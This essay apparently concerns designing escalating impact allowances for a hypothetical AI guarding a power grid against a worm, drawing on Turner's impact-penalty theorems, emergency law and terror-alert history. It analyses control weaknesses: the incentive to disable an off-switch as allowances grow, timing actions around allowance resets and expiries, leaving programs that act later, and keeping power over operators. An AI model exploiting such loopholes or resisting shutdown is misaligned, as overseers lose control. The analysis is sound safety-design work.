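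Mohammadi's fifty purchasing agents, each with its own cap, had the same weakness. A shared allowance prevents this, but one false alarm can use it up before a real emergency starts.

A reasonable compromise is to keep a separate account for each threat and put one ceiling on the total. The difficulty comes when the accounts add up to more than the ceiling. Suppose the rule allows 80,000 units for the worm and 60,000 for a flood, with a ceiling of 100,000. Cutting both in proportion leaves about 57,000 for the worm. If containing the worm takes all 80,000, it escapes anyway, and the guardian has taken thousands of computers out of service for little benefit. It would be better to allow the full 80,000 for the worm and the remaining 20,000 for the flood, provided that 20,000 is enough to do some good. If the flood and the worm would both cause the same blackout, the overseers also need to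 check that they have counted that loss only once.

### Necessity and proportionality

At hour 24, the rule gives the guardian 10,000 units if the chance of the million-hour loss is 10%, but containing the worm takes only 384. The other 9,616 units permit actions that nobody needs. A ceiling of 100,000 does not help because the allowance is already below it, and lowering the ceiling would only restrict the guardian when it faced a more severe threat.

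Human rights law offers an analogy for a guardian AI, though no evidence that its tests would work on one. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, lets a government suspend some of its obligations during an officially declared emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It may do so only "to the extent strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". Lawyers call the suspension a derogation.

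This area of law relies mainly on two tests, necessity and proportionality. A measure must be needed for its purpose, and its harm must be in keeping with what it protects. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, sets out the test for restrictions on movement in *General Comment 27, Freedom of movement (Art.12)* (1999). A restriction must be capable of achieving its purpose, be the least intrusive of the measures that might achieve it, and be proportionate to the interest it protects.

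The three worm plans compared earlier (isolating the infected computers, their neighbours as well, or the whole region) all fit within 10,000 units, so the allowance is no help in choosing between them. Under the least-intrusive test, the guardian must choose the first plan if the purpose is to stop the worm from spreading. If the purpose is to prevent as much damage as possible, only the regional plan achieves it, so the test does not restrain the guardian. People therefore have to write down the purpose before the emergency, and it should be something the guardian can finish.

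The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), a set of guidelines for interpreting the treaty, adds several requirements that carry over well:

- The government has to justify the restriction. Its critics do not have to show that the restriction is unjustified.
- An emergency measure is not strictly required if ordinary measures would be adequate.
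- Each measure must respond to a danger that is actual or imminent. Fear of a potential danger is not enough.
- The judgement of the national authorities about what the situation requires is not conclusive.

The second requirement matters on the first day of the worm. Isolating the one infected computer for a day takes 24 units, and the guardian already has 100, so it does not need a larger allowance yet, however severe the threat may become. The simple rule would have given it 10,000 units that day if the chance of the million-hour loss was already 10%.

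Under the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), a government must justify declaring an emergency and then justify each measure that it bases on the declaration. The measures must be limited in duration, area and subject matter. The Committee considers the ordinary power to restrict movement and assembly generally enough in natural catastrophes, violent mass demonstrations and major industrial accidents. For a guardian, this suggests a permission limited to a particular place and tool, such as 384 units for isolating computers in one part of the grid. The guardian could not use those units to rewrite software somewhere else.

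These tests can go straight into the rule:

allowance = the smallest of C, k × p × L, and the impact of the least intrusive plan that achieves the stated purpose

At hour 24 the three numbers are 100,000, 10,000 and 384, so the guardian's allowance is 384. The overseers might add a quarter to allow for mistakes, making it 480. The guardian has to stop and ask if even the least intrusive plan exceeds the second number. For example, if the chance of the million-hour loss at hour 48 is only 5%, the second number is 5,000 and the least intrusive plan has an impact of 6,144. By the chosen k, that is too much harm for the size of the threat, so people should make the decision.

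Legal tests work only if somebody other than the government applies them, and the record of such checks in emergencies is discouraging. The International Law Association reviewed three decades of state practice in the final report of its committee on human rights in times of emergency. It found that governments tend to concentrate decisions in the executive during emergencies, that parliaments may pass measures with little or no debate, and that courts may defer to the executive so that it can act quickly. In France, constitutional questions about the law behind the Covid-19 health emergency were decided only months later. A guardian fighting the worm would need a check within minutes. Since the guardian may also gain from overstating the threat, a separate system should estimate the least intrusive plan, and people should review its estimates afterwards.

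### How far the allowance can rise before a catastrophe fits inside it

Necessity keeps the allowance small when a small response is enough. When the response has to be large, a larger allowance may also permit a plan that would itself be a catastrophe. Turner has a mathematical result about this risk for an AI that is penalized for impact.

The AI chooses the plan with the highest value of score − (impact / R), as in the earlier comparison of caps and penalties. In Turner's formula, R is the allowance N times the impact unit, so tripling N triples R. A larger R shrinks the penalty for each unit of impact, so the AI switches to a bigger plan when R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra score.

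The three plans for the worm are scored in millions of dollars of damage prevented, and waiting scores 0. Isolating the 16 infected computers has an impact of 384 units and scores 5, so the AI prefers it to waiting once R passes 384 ÷ 5 ≈ 77. Isolating the region adds 5,616 units of impact and 15 to the score, so the AI switches to that plan once R passes 5,616 ÷ 15 ≈ 374. The middle plan, which also isolates the neighbours, is never the best choice because it prevents too little extra damage for its extra impact. If isolating the region would be a catastrophe, the operators can safely raise R from 77 to 374, a nearly fivefold increase, but no further. The R of 1,000 in the earlier example is far past that limit.

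In practice nobody can list every plan that a powerful AI might find, but Turner's theorem requires only a few numbers and a score that runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that reasonable plans have at most 1,000 units of impact and score between 0.4 and 0.7, and that every catastrophic plan has at least 10,000 units of impact.

1. Since no plan can score more than 1, a catastrophic plan cannot beat waiting until R reaches 10,000.
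2. The best reasonable plan scores at least 0.3 more than any plan that falls short of reasonable, and it costs at most 1,000 units more. It therefore beats all such plans once R passes 1,000 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3,333.
3. Between 3,333 and 10,000, the AI chooses a plan that is good enough and not catastrophic.

The safe range allows R to triple. Turner counts only the increase, so he calls this a safety margin of 2. In general, the ratio of impacts multiplied by the gap in scores must be at least 1 plus the margin. Here the product is 10 × 0.3 = 3, which allows a margin of 2.

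A finer version of the theorem gives a wider margin. A catastrophic plan has to beat both waiting and the reasonable plan. It has at least 9,000 more units of impact than the reasonable plan and scores at most 0.6 higher, so it cannot beat that plan before R reaches 15,000. R can therefore rise from 3,333 to 4.5 times that value. Turner gives the margin as 4.5, but by his own definition it should be 3.5.

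The margin is relative, so a safe starting point is essential. An operator who starts at R = 1 because the number looks small may already be past the danger point if the unit is large. Turner suggests starting at the impact of making one paperclip and raising R by that amount each time. He admits that people will always have to judge the ratio between catastrophic and reasonable impact informally, but he thinks they are at least judging the right quantity.

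### What the margin permits in an emergency

Tiers that multiply the allowance by ten do not fit within a margin of 2. A tenfold increase from 3,333 gives 33,333, well past the point at which a catastrophe could become the best plan. With a gap of 0.3 in scores, one tenfold increase is safe only if catastrophes have at least 33 times the impact of reasonable plans. Three tenfold increases, from 100 units to 100,000, require a ratio of more than 3,300. Smaller steps do not create more room, because the margin limits the total rise. Even with the finer theorem, R can double only twice from 3,333.

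Small steps also let people watch what the AI does at each level before they go on. Turner recommends starting with a small N, raising it slowly and stopping as soon as the AI is useful, because nobody knows in advance which new plans the next step will allow. He concedes another researcher's point that the procedure tempts people to take one step too many. An emergency strengthens that temptation, because the threat grows while the operators watch. Going from 100 units to 100,000 takes ten doublings, and if the operators watch for an hour after each one, the worm more than triples in size. The operators would have to do most of the watching beforehand, in drills with a simulated worm.

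Another reason to give a guardian a hard cap is that it leaves more room to raise the allowance. If the AI can never exceed its allowance, every reasonable plan fits under a cap of 1,000 units and no catastrophe fits under a cap below 10,000, whatever the scores. The cap can therefore rise almost tenfold, compared with threefold for the penalty in the basic theorem.

The theorem also assumes that the list of reasonable plans stays the same while the allowance rises. That assumption fails in the situations a guardian is meant to handle, where the allowance rises because a new threat has made a larger response reasonable. The plans that would black out the grid, however, stay the same size. In the table, a blackout has an impact of 120,000 units and the gap in scores is 0.3.

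| Hours since first infection | Impact of the reasonable response | Blackout ÷ reasonable response | How far R can rise under the basic theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 384 | 313 | 94 times |
| 48 | 6,144 | 20 | 5.9 times |
| 72 | 98,304 | 1.2 | no guarantee |

By hour 72, the response is nearly as large as the catastrophe, and the theorem guarantees nothing. A hard cap can still separate them, but it has to lie between 98,304 and 120,000 units. A guardian that acts at hour 24 needs fewer units, and its overseers are much less likely to allow a disaster by mistake.

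A real threat can also change which plans are acceptable. Cutting off a region's power for a day would normally be a catastrophe, but it might be acceptable if the alternative were losing the grid for months. If the guardian could make this decision itself, it could justify almost any plan by describing a bad enough threat. People should decide beforehand, for each kind of threat, which plans would become acceptable and on what evidence.

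### The off-switch and acts that no allowance should cover

Raising the allowance also weakens the protection of the off-switch. In Turner's example, disabling the switch carries a penalty of 1.9 units, so raising the allowance from one unit to two would permit it. His theorem's guarantee that the AI leaves the switch alone holds only while the scaled penalty, 1.9 divided by N, is above 1.

At N = 2, the scaled penalty is 0.95. The AI thinks a person is 95% likely to switch it off, so if staying on would bring a perfect score, disabling the switch gains 95% of that score on average, which equals the penalty. Above N = 2, the AI has a reason to disable the switch whenever staying on is worth enough to it.

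| Allowance N | Scaled penalty for disabling the switch | Score from staying on that makes it break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 (impossible) |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 | 0.002 |

The unit in this example, 0.5, is very large, half the biggest penalty any action can have. If the unit were the impact of one paperclip, the protection would hold up to a much larger allowance. Before scaling, the penalty for disabling the switch is 0.95, so the guarantee holds at an allowance of 100,000 only if the unit is smaller than 0.95 ÷ 100,000, or about one hundred-thousandth. Turner expects that cautious choices of N and the unit would almost always leave the scaled penalty far above 1. That seems plausible for a small allowance, but nobody has measured the unit for a real system. The unit's size matters most at the highest tier, because an emergency is also when a guardian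 has most to gain from staying on.

It would be safer to bar the AI from interfering with its off-switch however severe the threat, instead of counting interference against its allowance. Emergency law offers a precedent. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lists rights that a government may not suspend in any emergency, including the right to life and freedom from torture and slavery. Under the Siracusa Principles, this holds even when the stated purpose is to save the nation. The UN Human Rights Committee explains that some of these rights are listed because suspending them can never become necessary. For example, no emergency requires a government to imprison people for failing to pay a contractual debt.

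A ban on disabling the off-switch fits that reasoning fairly well, since stopping a worm should not require a guardian that nobody can stop. The strongest objection is that the worm might press the switch, giving the guardian a good reason to defend the switch. But the people who build it can protect it against outsiders before any emergency, and it is better to lose the guardian to an attacker than to let the guardian decide which shutdown commands are genuine.

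The ban has to cover more than the switch. The Committee extends the protection of the listed rights to the procedures that secure them, such as access to a court, because a right does little good if nobody can enforce it. The equivalents for a guardian are the channel that carries the shutdown command, the records that people use to decide whether to send it, and the software that keeps the count of impact. The guardian should not be permitted to change any of these, whatever its allowance.

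## Escalation tiers and the rules for moving up and down

The stepped rule gives the grid's guardian one of four daily allowances, from 100 to 100,000 units, according to the expected loss. A continuous curve would match the allowance to the threat more closely, but with four fixed levels, staff can rehearse the 10,000-unit tier and the grid's operators can learn in advance what it will mean for them. If a curve set the allowance at 4,370 units, someone would have to work out what that permits.

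The US system of terror alerts offers some evidence that levels help people plan. A task force that reviewed the system in 2009 criticised much of it but praised the detailed plans that thousands of public agencies, emergency services and companies had made for each level, according to a summary published by Security Debrief.

Rehearsal can also be a condition for using a tier. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes rules for automated cyber defence under which the software loses its authority to act if a rehearsal of undoing its actions fails or takes too long, and regains it only after a new test.

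### What a tier has to specify

A tier's rules have to cover more than the allowance. This invented example sets out the 10,000-unit tier for the power grid's guardian.

| Part of the tier | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Isolate control computers and block network links, but never change software |
| Allowance | 10,000 units a day |
| Evidence for entry | Two independent monitoring systems put the expected loss at 100,000 machine-hours or more |
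| Evidence for exit | For 12 hours, the expected loss if the guardian lifted its measures stays below 50,000 machine-hours |
| Minimum stay | 12 hours, unless people order the guardian down sooner |
| Maximum stay | 3 days |
| Who hears of it | The duty overseer at once, the grid's operators and the regulator within an hour |

The list of permitted actions rules out rewriting the control software. The impact limit alone would not prevent this, because the rewrite would use none of the allowance.

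Kang and colleagues define permission by which machines the software may act on, when it may act, how sensitive the data is, and which responses it may use. In one of their scenarios, a defender is allowed to cancel login credentials across a whole organisation. Maintenance makes the clocks drift, so the staff's one-time login codes fail. The defender mistakes the failures for an attack and locks out every legitimate user. To prevent this, they would no longer let the software choose organisation-wide cancellation alone, and would offer it narrower actions, such as limiting the rate of login attempts. The scenarios are thought experiments, and nobody has measured how the rules work in a real security team.

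Tiers can also differ in how easily people can undo the permitted actions. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for automated network defence, allows reversible containment once a second program has checked it and reserves irreversible changes for a human. Finner and colleagues describe three levels of autonomy for self-repairing systems. The lowest mainly keeps logs, the middle one allows limited configuration changes, and the highest lets the system change its configuration and its own rules for responding. A guardian should never be allowed to change its own rules for responding, because those might include the rules for its tiers.

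Notifying people is useful only if someone can respond. Kang and colleagues propose using records of how quickly staff have answered earlier alerts to estimate the probability that a qualified person could override the software within a set time. Overseers could require a minimum probability before a high tier opens. The tier would then stay closed at 3 a.m. with nobody on duty, however strong the evidence of a threat.

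### Different thresholds for entry and exit

Suppose the 1,000-unit tier opens when the expected loss reaches 10,000 machine-hours and closes when it falls below that. The estimate will fluctuate as reports arrive. At 11,000, the guardian may isolate all sixteen computers that carry the worm at hour 24. If the estimate then falls to 9,000, its allowance drops to 100 units, which is enough to isolate only four. It would have to reconnect twelve infected computers, and the worm would start to spread again.

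*Eureka* (2026) describes the same fault in software that can switch back and forth between two ways of organising its work because of small errors in an estimate. The remedy is a higher threshold for entry than for exit. Suppose the 1,000-unit tier opens at 10,000 machine-hours and closes below 5,000. Once open, it stays open when estimates vary between 9,000 and 11,000.

The gap delays the way down. If the estimated loss halves every h hours once the threat fades, then

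extra time in the tier = h × log₂(entry threshold ÷ exit threshold)

With h = 12, an exit threshold at half the entry threshold delays each exit by 12 hours, and one at a tenth delays it by about 40. These delays do not build up from tier to tier. But 12 extra hours with an allowance of 100,000 units a day are far more dangerous than 12 extra hours with 1,000. The gap between the entry and exit thresholds should therefore be narrowest at the top tier, where the overseers can use more monitoring systems to steady the estimate.

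*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a gap between switching thresholds guarantees a minimum time between switches. The proof assumes that the score used to decide when to switch changes smoothly and so takes time to cross the gap. A new report can move a guardian's threat estimate across the gap in one step, so each tier also needs a minimum stay measured in clock time. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) uses a similar result to calculate how wide the gap should be, but states that its assumptions have not been established for AI agents.

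The guardian's own success can also cause switching. Once the guardian has isolated every infected computer, the worm stops spreading and the threat looks small. If the tier closes for that reason, the guardian has to lift the quarantine and the worm spreads again. The exit test should therefore use the expected loss if the guardian lifted its measures, as in the table. That estimate is harder to make and, like the estimate of the least intrusive plan, should come from a separate system.

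### When the worm grows faster than the permission

Suppose people need 12 hours to approve each step and the guardian has to move up one tier at a time. The three steps to the top tier take 36 hours. The worm doubles every 6 hours, so by then it is 64 times larger.

The guardian can still catch up by moving up tiers, because each step multiplies its allowance by ten while the worm only quadruples during a 12-hour decision. If each decision took more than about 20 hours, the worm would grow more than tenfold per step and the guardian would fall further behind. Even with 12-hour decisions, the guardian has to start early because there are only three steps. For simplicity, the table assumes that the guardian isolates nothing until it can isolate every infected computer. The two middle columns give the time of containment and the units needed to isolate those computers for a day.

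| Hour of the request | Infected computers | One tier at a time | Straight to the tier it will need | Units for 12 hours' isolation at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 8 | Hour 30, 768 units | Hour 30, 768 units | 96 |
| 24 | 16 | Hour 48, 6,144 units | Hour 36, 1,536 units | 192 |
| 36 | 64 | Hour 72, 98,304 units | Hour 48, 6,144 units | 768 |
| 42 | 128 | Too late | Hour 54, 12,288 units | 1,536 |
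| 60 | 1,024 | Too late | Hour 72, 98,304 units | 12,288 |

If the guardian can skip tiers, it can wait until hour 60 to ask for a higher one, instead of hour 36. The overseers have to allow for how much the guardian's needs will grow while they decide. At hour 24 it needs 384 units, which fits in the 1,000-unit tier, but 12 hours later it needs 1,536.

If tiers can be skipped, a single mistaken decision can raise the allowance a thousandfold. If each decision lets through one false alarm in ten, and the errors are independent, three decisions in a row let one false alarm in a thousand reach the top tier, compared with one in ten for a single decision. The real difference is probably smaller, because people who rely on the same faulty sensor tend to make the same mistake.

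The other remedy is for the guardian to act first. It takes a small provisional grant as soon as the evidence reaches the entry threshold, and people decide within 12 hours whether it may continue. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar level of autonomy for security software, in which the machine acts alone within limits that people approved beforehand. Its actions must be reversible, and people can stop it at any time and check a sample of its actions afterwards. Kang and colleagues also allow temporary extra permission. For example, the defender could isolate important machines that are normally off limits, given strong signs of ransomware and a recent check on the software's integrity.

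A provisional grant of 1,000 units can isolate 83 computers for 12 hours, which is enough if the guardian acts by about hour 38. A false alarm would put 83 healthy computers out of service before anyone had checked the evidence. In a grid of 10,000 control computers, where it takes 5,000 to cause a blackout, that is tolerable. But an attacker who can trigger one false alarm can trigger more, so the guardian should not get another provisional grant until a person has reviewed the last one. This limit has to cover all threats together, or the attacker will invent a new threat each time to trigger another grant.

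False alarms are a problem for current AI systems. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, gave four leading models 40 simulated security incidents each, with misleading instructions planted in the evidence. GPT-5.2 took containment action in every incident, at step 4 of 15 on average, and took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until step 10.6 on average and took a wrong action in 45% of incidents, the lowest share, partly because it took containment action in only 62.5% of them. When it did act, it took a wrong action in 72% of incidents, so its longer investigation made it only a little more accurate. The models always identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted against innocent targets too. These are small simulated tests, and newer models may do better.

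Whether speed is worth such errors depends on how fast the threat grows and how slowly people answer. If people take 20 minutes to answer, a worm that doubles every 6 hours grows by about 4% while the AI waits, so acting first would gain almost nothing. A worm that doubles every 10 minutes would quadruple in the same time. People may also answer late because they have too much to read. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the defence of a very large computer network and found that analysts' attention, not computing power, limits a detection team. When the network grew tenfold, the share of attacks found with at most ten false alarms a day fell by half.

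The best remedy for the worm in the grid is probably a faster human decision. If trained staff were on duty around the clock and decided each step in half an hour, the guardian would reach the top tier in 90 minutes, and the worm would grow by less than a fifth. But half an hour is a short time in which to decide whether to grant 100,000 units, so the staff would have to rehearse it.

### The US terror alert system

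Terror alerts provide the longest public record of moving between fixed levels. In March 2002, President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Advisory System, with five levels coloured green, blue, yellow, orange and red. It started at yellow. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008) notes that federal departments had to use the system, and lists vague warnings and the cost of level changes among the problems for Congress to consider.

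The government changed the level sixteen times, in eight rises and eight falls.

| Date of the rise | Where it applied | Days until the fall | Main reason for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | Whole country | 14 | The anniversary of the 2001 attacks had passed |
| 7 February 2003 | Whole country | 20 | New intelligence, and the Hajj period had ended |
| 17 March 2003 | Whole country | 30 | A review of the intelligence |
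| 20 May 2003 | Whole country | 10 | Fewer warnings, and the Memorial Day holiday had passed |
| 21 December 2003 | Whole country | 19 | The holidays had passed |
| 1 August 2004 | Financial sector in and around New York and Washington | 101 | Permanent protective measures were in place |
| 7 July 2005 | Mass transit | 36 | Long-term security measures were in place |
| 10 August 2006 | Aviation, red for flights from Britain and orange for the rest | 3 for red | Britain had lowered its own level, but orange remained |

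The US homeland security threat level never fell below yellow. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* observed that yellow had in effect become the default, which made the two lowest levels useless. Aviation stayed at orange after August 2006 without anyone having to decide to keep it there. The Department of Homeland Security's status page, *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010), still listed airlines at orange on 2 November 2010.

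Still, the system's record is better than its reputation. Every nationwide alert ended within 30 days. Four of the five concerned a holiday, an anniversary or a pilgrimage, so officials had an obvious time to lower the level once the date passed. The plot against airliners had no such date. In the financial sector and on mass transit, the level came down because the extra protection had become permanent. A guardian's overseers could likewise raise the ordinary allowance and then lower the tier, and the record would show a return to normal even though the ordinary allowance was now larger.

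The 2009 task force, led by the former FBI and CIA director William Webster and the former White House adviser Fran Townsend, found that the level rose more easily than it fell. It proposed that any raised level should return automatically to "guarded" within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. Six of the eight rises lasted longer than that and would have needed such a justification. The task force also wanted three levels instead of five, with "guarded" as the new baseline, and asked for written criteria and dedicated staff, neither of which the system had.

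According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), Webster said the burden of proof would fall on those who wanted to keep the threat level raised. One council member thought New York and Washington had been at orange ever since the 2001 attacks. Webster replied that most of the country was at yellow. The public probably learned little from the level if even a member of the government's advisory council was unsure what it was.

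In April 2011 the National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colour-coded threat levels with two kinds of alert, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for a specific one that was about to happen. DHS's *NTAS Process* (2011) requires every alert to carry an end date, and according to GantNews the alert lapses automatically on that date. Senior officials discuss whether to recommend an alert, and the Secretary of Homeland Security decides. The department then reviews the protective measures until it modifies, extends or ends the alert.

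The new thresholds left no way to issue general warnings. ASDWA's *DHS Modifies Threat Alert System* (2015) reports that in December 2015 the department added a "bulletin" for information that did not meet the standard for an alert. Designers of a guardian AI should expect similar pressure to add a tier just above the ordinary one, where the guardian could stay indefinitely on weak evidence.

An alert mainly tells people to be careful, whereas a tier permits a machine to act. Alerts that lasted too long cost money and made the public indifferent. A tier that lasts too long leaves a powerful system able to do great damage, and indifference makes that worse because fewer people are watching. Officials have much the same incentive to keep the level high in both cases, since whoever lowers it the day before an attack will take the blame. Without a rule for descent, a tier comes down only if someone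 accepts that risk. If the tier closes unless somebody justifies keeping it open, no official has to take that risk to bring it down.

### Permissions for present AI agents

Many proposals now give AI agents graded permissions, but the grades usually depend on trust or stakes and seldom on an outside threat. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer, and treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also has five levels and predicts that most real applications will stay in the lowest three. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks and risk-based permissions for high-stakes ones, with automatic revocation.

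In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose that an agent move up a level in one skill at a time, and only when it needs fewer corrections than before and a person authorises the change. It moves down automatically if its work gets worse. They note that a low correction rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped checking carefully, and they recommend testing the reviewers from time to time. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and measured the quality of the agent's answers, so it did not test the rules for promotion and demotion.

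A greater threat raises a guardian's tier but is no evidence that the guardian has become more reliable. The guardian may even be less reliable in an emergency, because the conditions differ from those in which people tested it. It should therefore qualify for each tier in calm periods, through drills and a record of sound decisions, and enter that tier only when the threat requires it. If the guardian performs badly in the middle of an outbreak, automatically cutting its allowance to 100 units would release most of the quarantine, so people have to be ready to take over the isolation before the cut.

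Canale's simulation gives some support for keeping the rules outside the AI. In a simulated network that resembled Google's published infrastructure, a language model sorted the security alerts. On its own, the model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also dismissed 31–44% of the real attacks. Canale then added a fixed policy that sent the most serious alerts to human analysts whatever the model concluded. In three simulated worlds, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks that the policy left to it, but in three further worlds it dismissed four attacks. The complete system still missed about two attacks in five, so the evidence for opening a tier may never arrive.

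People often loosen permissions informally. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a usage study by the AI company Anthropic, in which new users of its programming tool let the AI approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, a share that rises as they gain experience. Their growing trust may well be justified, but no rule tightens the permissions again.

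Lowering the tier also has to affect actions already under way. Suppose the guardian gets approval at the 100,000-unit tier to isolate a region, and the order is still in a queue when the tier falls. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) handles this by numbering each version of an agent's authority. Every approval carries the number that was current when the agent received it, and a checkpoint just before the action takes effect rejects any approval with an old number. The agent then has to ask again under the narrower permission. In a test with a simulated trading agent, the checkpoint rejected outdated orders before they reached the simulated broker. The checkpoint cannot undo actions that have already taken effect, so computers the guardian has isolated stay isolated until someone reconnects them.

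## Ending a raised allowance when the threat has passed

The 10,000-unit tier in the power-grid example closes after three days at the latest, which is fixed-time expiry. It closes sooner if the expected loss stays below 50,000 machine-hours for 12 hours, which is conditional expiry because it depends on the threat. The grid numbers in this section are again invented.

### A date and a condition

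Anyone can check whether the expiry date has passed without judging how dangerous the worm still is. But the date doesn't change with the threat, so a three-day limit may end the allowance while the worm is still spreading, or let the guardian keep 10,000 units a day that it no longer needs.

A condition for ending a raised allowance can follow the threat, but somebody has to decide when it is met, and for some threats nobody can. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), a legal scholar's proposal for emergency powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, contrasts war between states, which ends with a public surrender, armistice or treaty, with terrorism, where a network may dissolve into other groups with no clear line between them. For a guardian AI, the threat from an asteroid is plainly over once it has passed the Earth. The end of a computer worm is harder to establish, because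 a scan that finds 99% of infected computers still misses about 41 out of 4,096.

The guardian should not certify that the threat has passed, for the same reason that it should not estimate its own threats. The grid's operators are biased the other way, toward declaring the threat over, because the quarantine disrupts their work. A reasonable arrangement is for a separate monitoring system to estimate how many infected computers remain, and for an official who neither requested the tier nor runs the grid to sign the finding.

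The tier should end on its expiry date or when the official certifies that the worm is gone, whichever comes first. If the official wrongly refuses to certify, the expiry date limits the error to three days. No such limit exists for certifying too early, so certifying needs stronger evidence than waiting does.

### Why the permission should lapse unless someone acts

Designers also have to choose what happens to a raised tier when the overseers make no decision, either because they disagree or because they have stopped paying attention. The alert level for American aviation stayed at orange for years this way. If the tier expires unless someone renews it, inattention leaves the guardian with less power.

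Ackerman uses the same default in his emergency constitution. The executive may act alone only until the legislature can meet and consider the matter, which he puts at one week if it is in session and at most two weeks if it is not. The emergency then ends unless a majority votes to continue it. He considers it a fatal mistake to let the executive both declare an emergency and prolong it, as European emergency regimes tended to do.

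This default protects people from the guardian but not from the worm, because an attacker who can keep the overseers from meeting, perhaps by cutting off their phones, can end the response by waiting. The damage is smaller if the guardian drops one tier at each expiry instead of going straight to 100 units. Suppose the top tier lasts at most one day, the 10,000-unit tier three days and the 1,000-unit tier a week. Then a guardian whose overseers have vanished returns to its ordinary allowance within 11 days, after using at most 100,000 + 30,000 + 7,000 = 137,000 units.

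### What it costs to stop too early

A worm that people have almost beaten is still dangerous if it doubles every few hours. If the response stops, the time until the worm is back at its peak is

time to return = doubling time × log₂(peak ÷ number still infected)

A worm cut to 5% of its peak needs about 4.3 doublings to return to that peak, which takes about 26 hours if it doubles every 6 hours. The table shows other stopping points for a worm that peaked at 4,096 computers.

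| Share of the peak still infected | Infected computers | Units needed to isolate them for a day | Hours until the worm is back at its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,048 | 49,152 | 6 |
| 10% | 410 | 9,840 | 20 |
| 5% | 205 | 4,920 | 26 |
| 1% | 41 | 984 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 96 | 60 |

The guardian can keep every remaining infected computer isolated with its ordinary 100 units only in the last row. The raised allowance can therefore end when the ordinary one is enough to contain the remaining threat, which is a better exit condition than a percentage.

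Reducing the infected share from 5% to 0.1% takes between five and six more halvings. If cleaning halves the number of infected computers every 6 hours, this needs another 34 hours and, if each computer returns to service once it is clean, a total of about 1,700 units. Containing the worm after a full relapse would take 98,304 units a day. Finishing the cleanup therefore uses far fewer units in this case, but only at a suitable tier. The 205 infected computers fit within 10,000 units a day, so the top tier can already close. Keeping it open for another day would let a mistaken guardian use 100,000 units, about as many as a day of containing a full relapse.

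### Faults that appear near the end of a period

A guardian that knows when its allowance ends can plan around that date. Turner lists a similar weakness among the flaws of his own impact measure. Past penalties count over a 100-year period, which he calls an epoch, and their total resets to zero when it ends.

To count slow consequences, the formula assumes that the AI takes an action and then waits until the epoch ends, and it compares what the AI can still achieve at that point. An action early in the epoch has decades to show its consequences, but this time shrinks as the epoch goes on, so the formula captures less of the long-term impact of later actions. The AI may therefore gain by postponing any action with lasting effects. The reset also gives it a reason to delay an action's effects until their impact no longer counts.

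Turner could not just remove the end date, because with an endless epoch the long-term effect of making one paperclip would probably shrink to nothing, and an impact unit of zero makes the AI stop acting. He also considered a horizon that moves forward with each step, but then the AI would seem to judge the same plan differently at different times. A century-long epoch at least keeps the problem remote, whereas a raised allowance lasts days, so its end is always close.

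Some of these faults carry over to a hard allowance:

- **The reset.** Suppose the account returns to zero at midnight, and the top tier allows 100,000 units a day. The guardian could switch off 5,000 computers from noon to noon, using 60,000 units on each side of midnight, and cause the blackout that the ceiling was supposed to prevent. Counting the units used in any 24 hours, instead of in each calendar day, closes this gap.
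- **Late action.** If the guardian isolates 4,000 computers ten minutes before the tier expires, the account shows only 667 units. If they stay off for a day, the real figure is 96,000. The account should charge for the whole planned outage at the start, or the order should end with the tier.
- **Delayed action.** The guardian could leave a program that runs after the expiry. A checkpoint like Shajari's stops outdated orders that pass through it, but a program already sitting on the target machine needs no further approval. The account has to charge for the program when the guardian installs it.

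A hard allowance also creates pressure to use up remaining units before they expire. This is another reason to combine the cap with a mild penalty for impact below it.

Turner mentions that people could address the problem of waiting by promising to shut the AI down if it acts again after a long period of doing nothing. That would be a poor rule for a guardian, which is supposed to do almost nothing for years and then respond to an emergency. An unpredictable ending might work better. If the tier closes at a random hour between 60 and 72, the guardian cannot time its last actions precisely. However, the operators need enough warning to take over, and a capable guardian may detect their preparations.

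Turner also proves that if the AI is certain it will be shut down before the epoch ends, whatever it does, all its long-term penalties become zero, so the unit becomes zero and the AI does nothing. Under his formula, then, overseers could not make a guardian safer by guaranteeing to switch it off after each emergency, because it would not respond to the emergency.

### What remains after the permission ends

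Operations that an AI has started may keep running after the AI is shut down, and Turner leaves open whether this is a problem. He expects that a shutdown would not push the total impact beyond the allowance, because his formula already assumes that the AI does nothing after each action. Even if he is right, somebody still has to look after what the AI has left behind.

In the power grid, the guardian might leave behind thousands of isolated computers, blocked network links and a temporary rule that operators need its approval to reconnect anything. The rule matters most, because it leaves the guardian with power over the operators after its allowance has fallen. Each measure should have an end date and a named person responsible for it from the moment the guardian introduces it.

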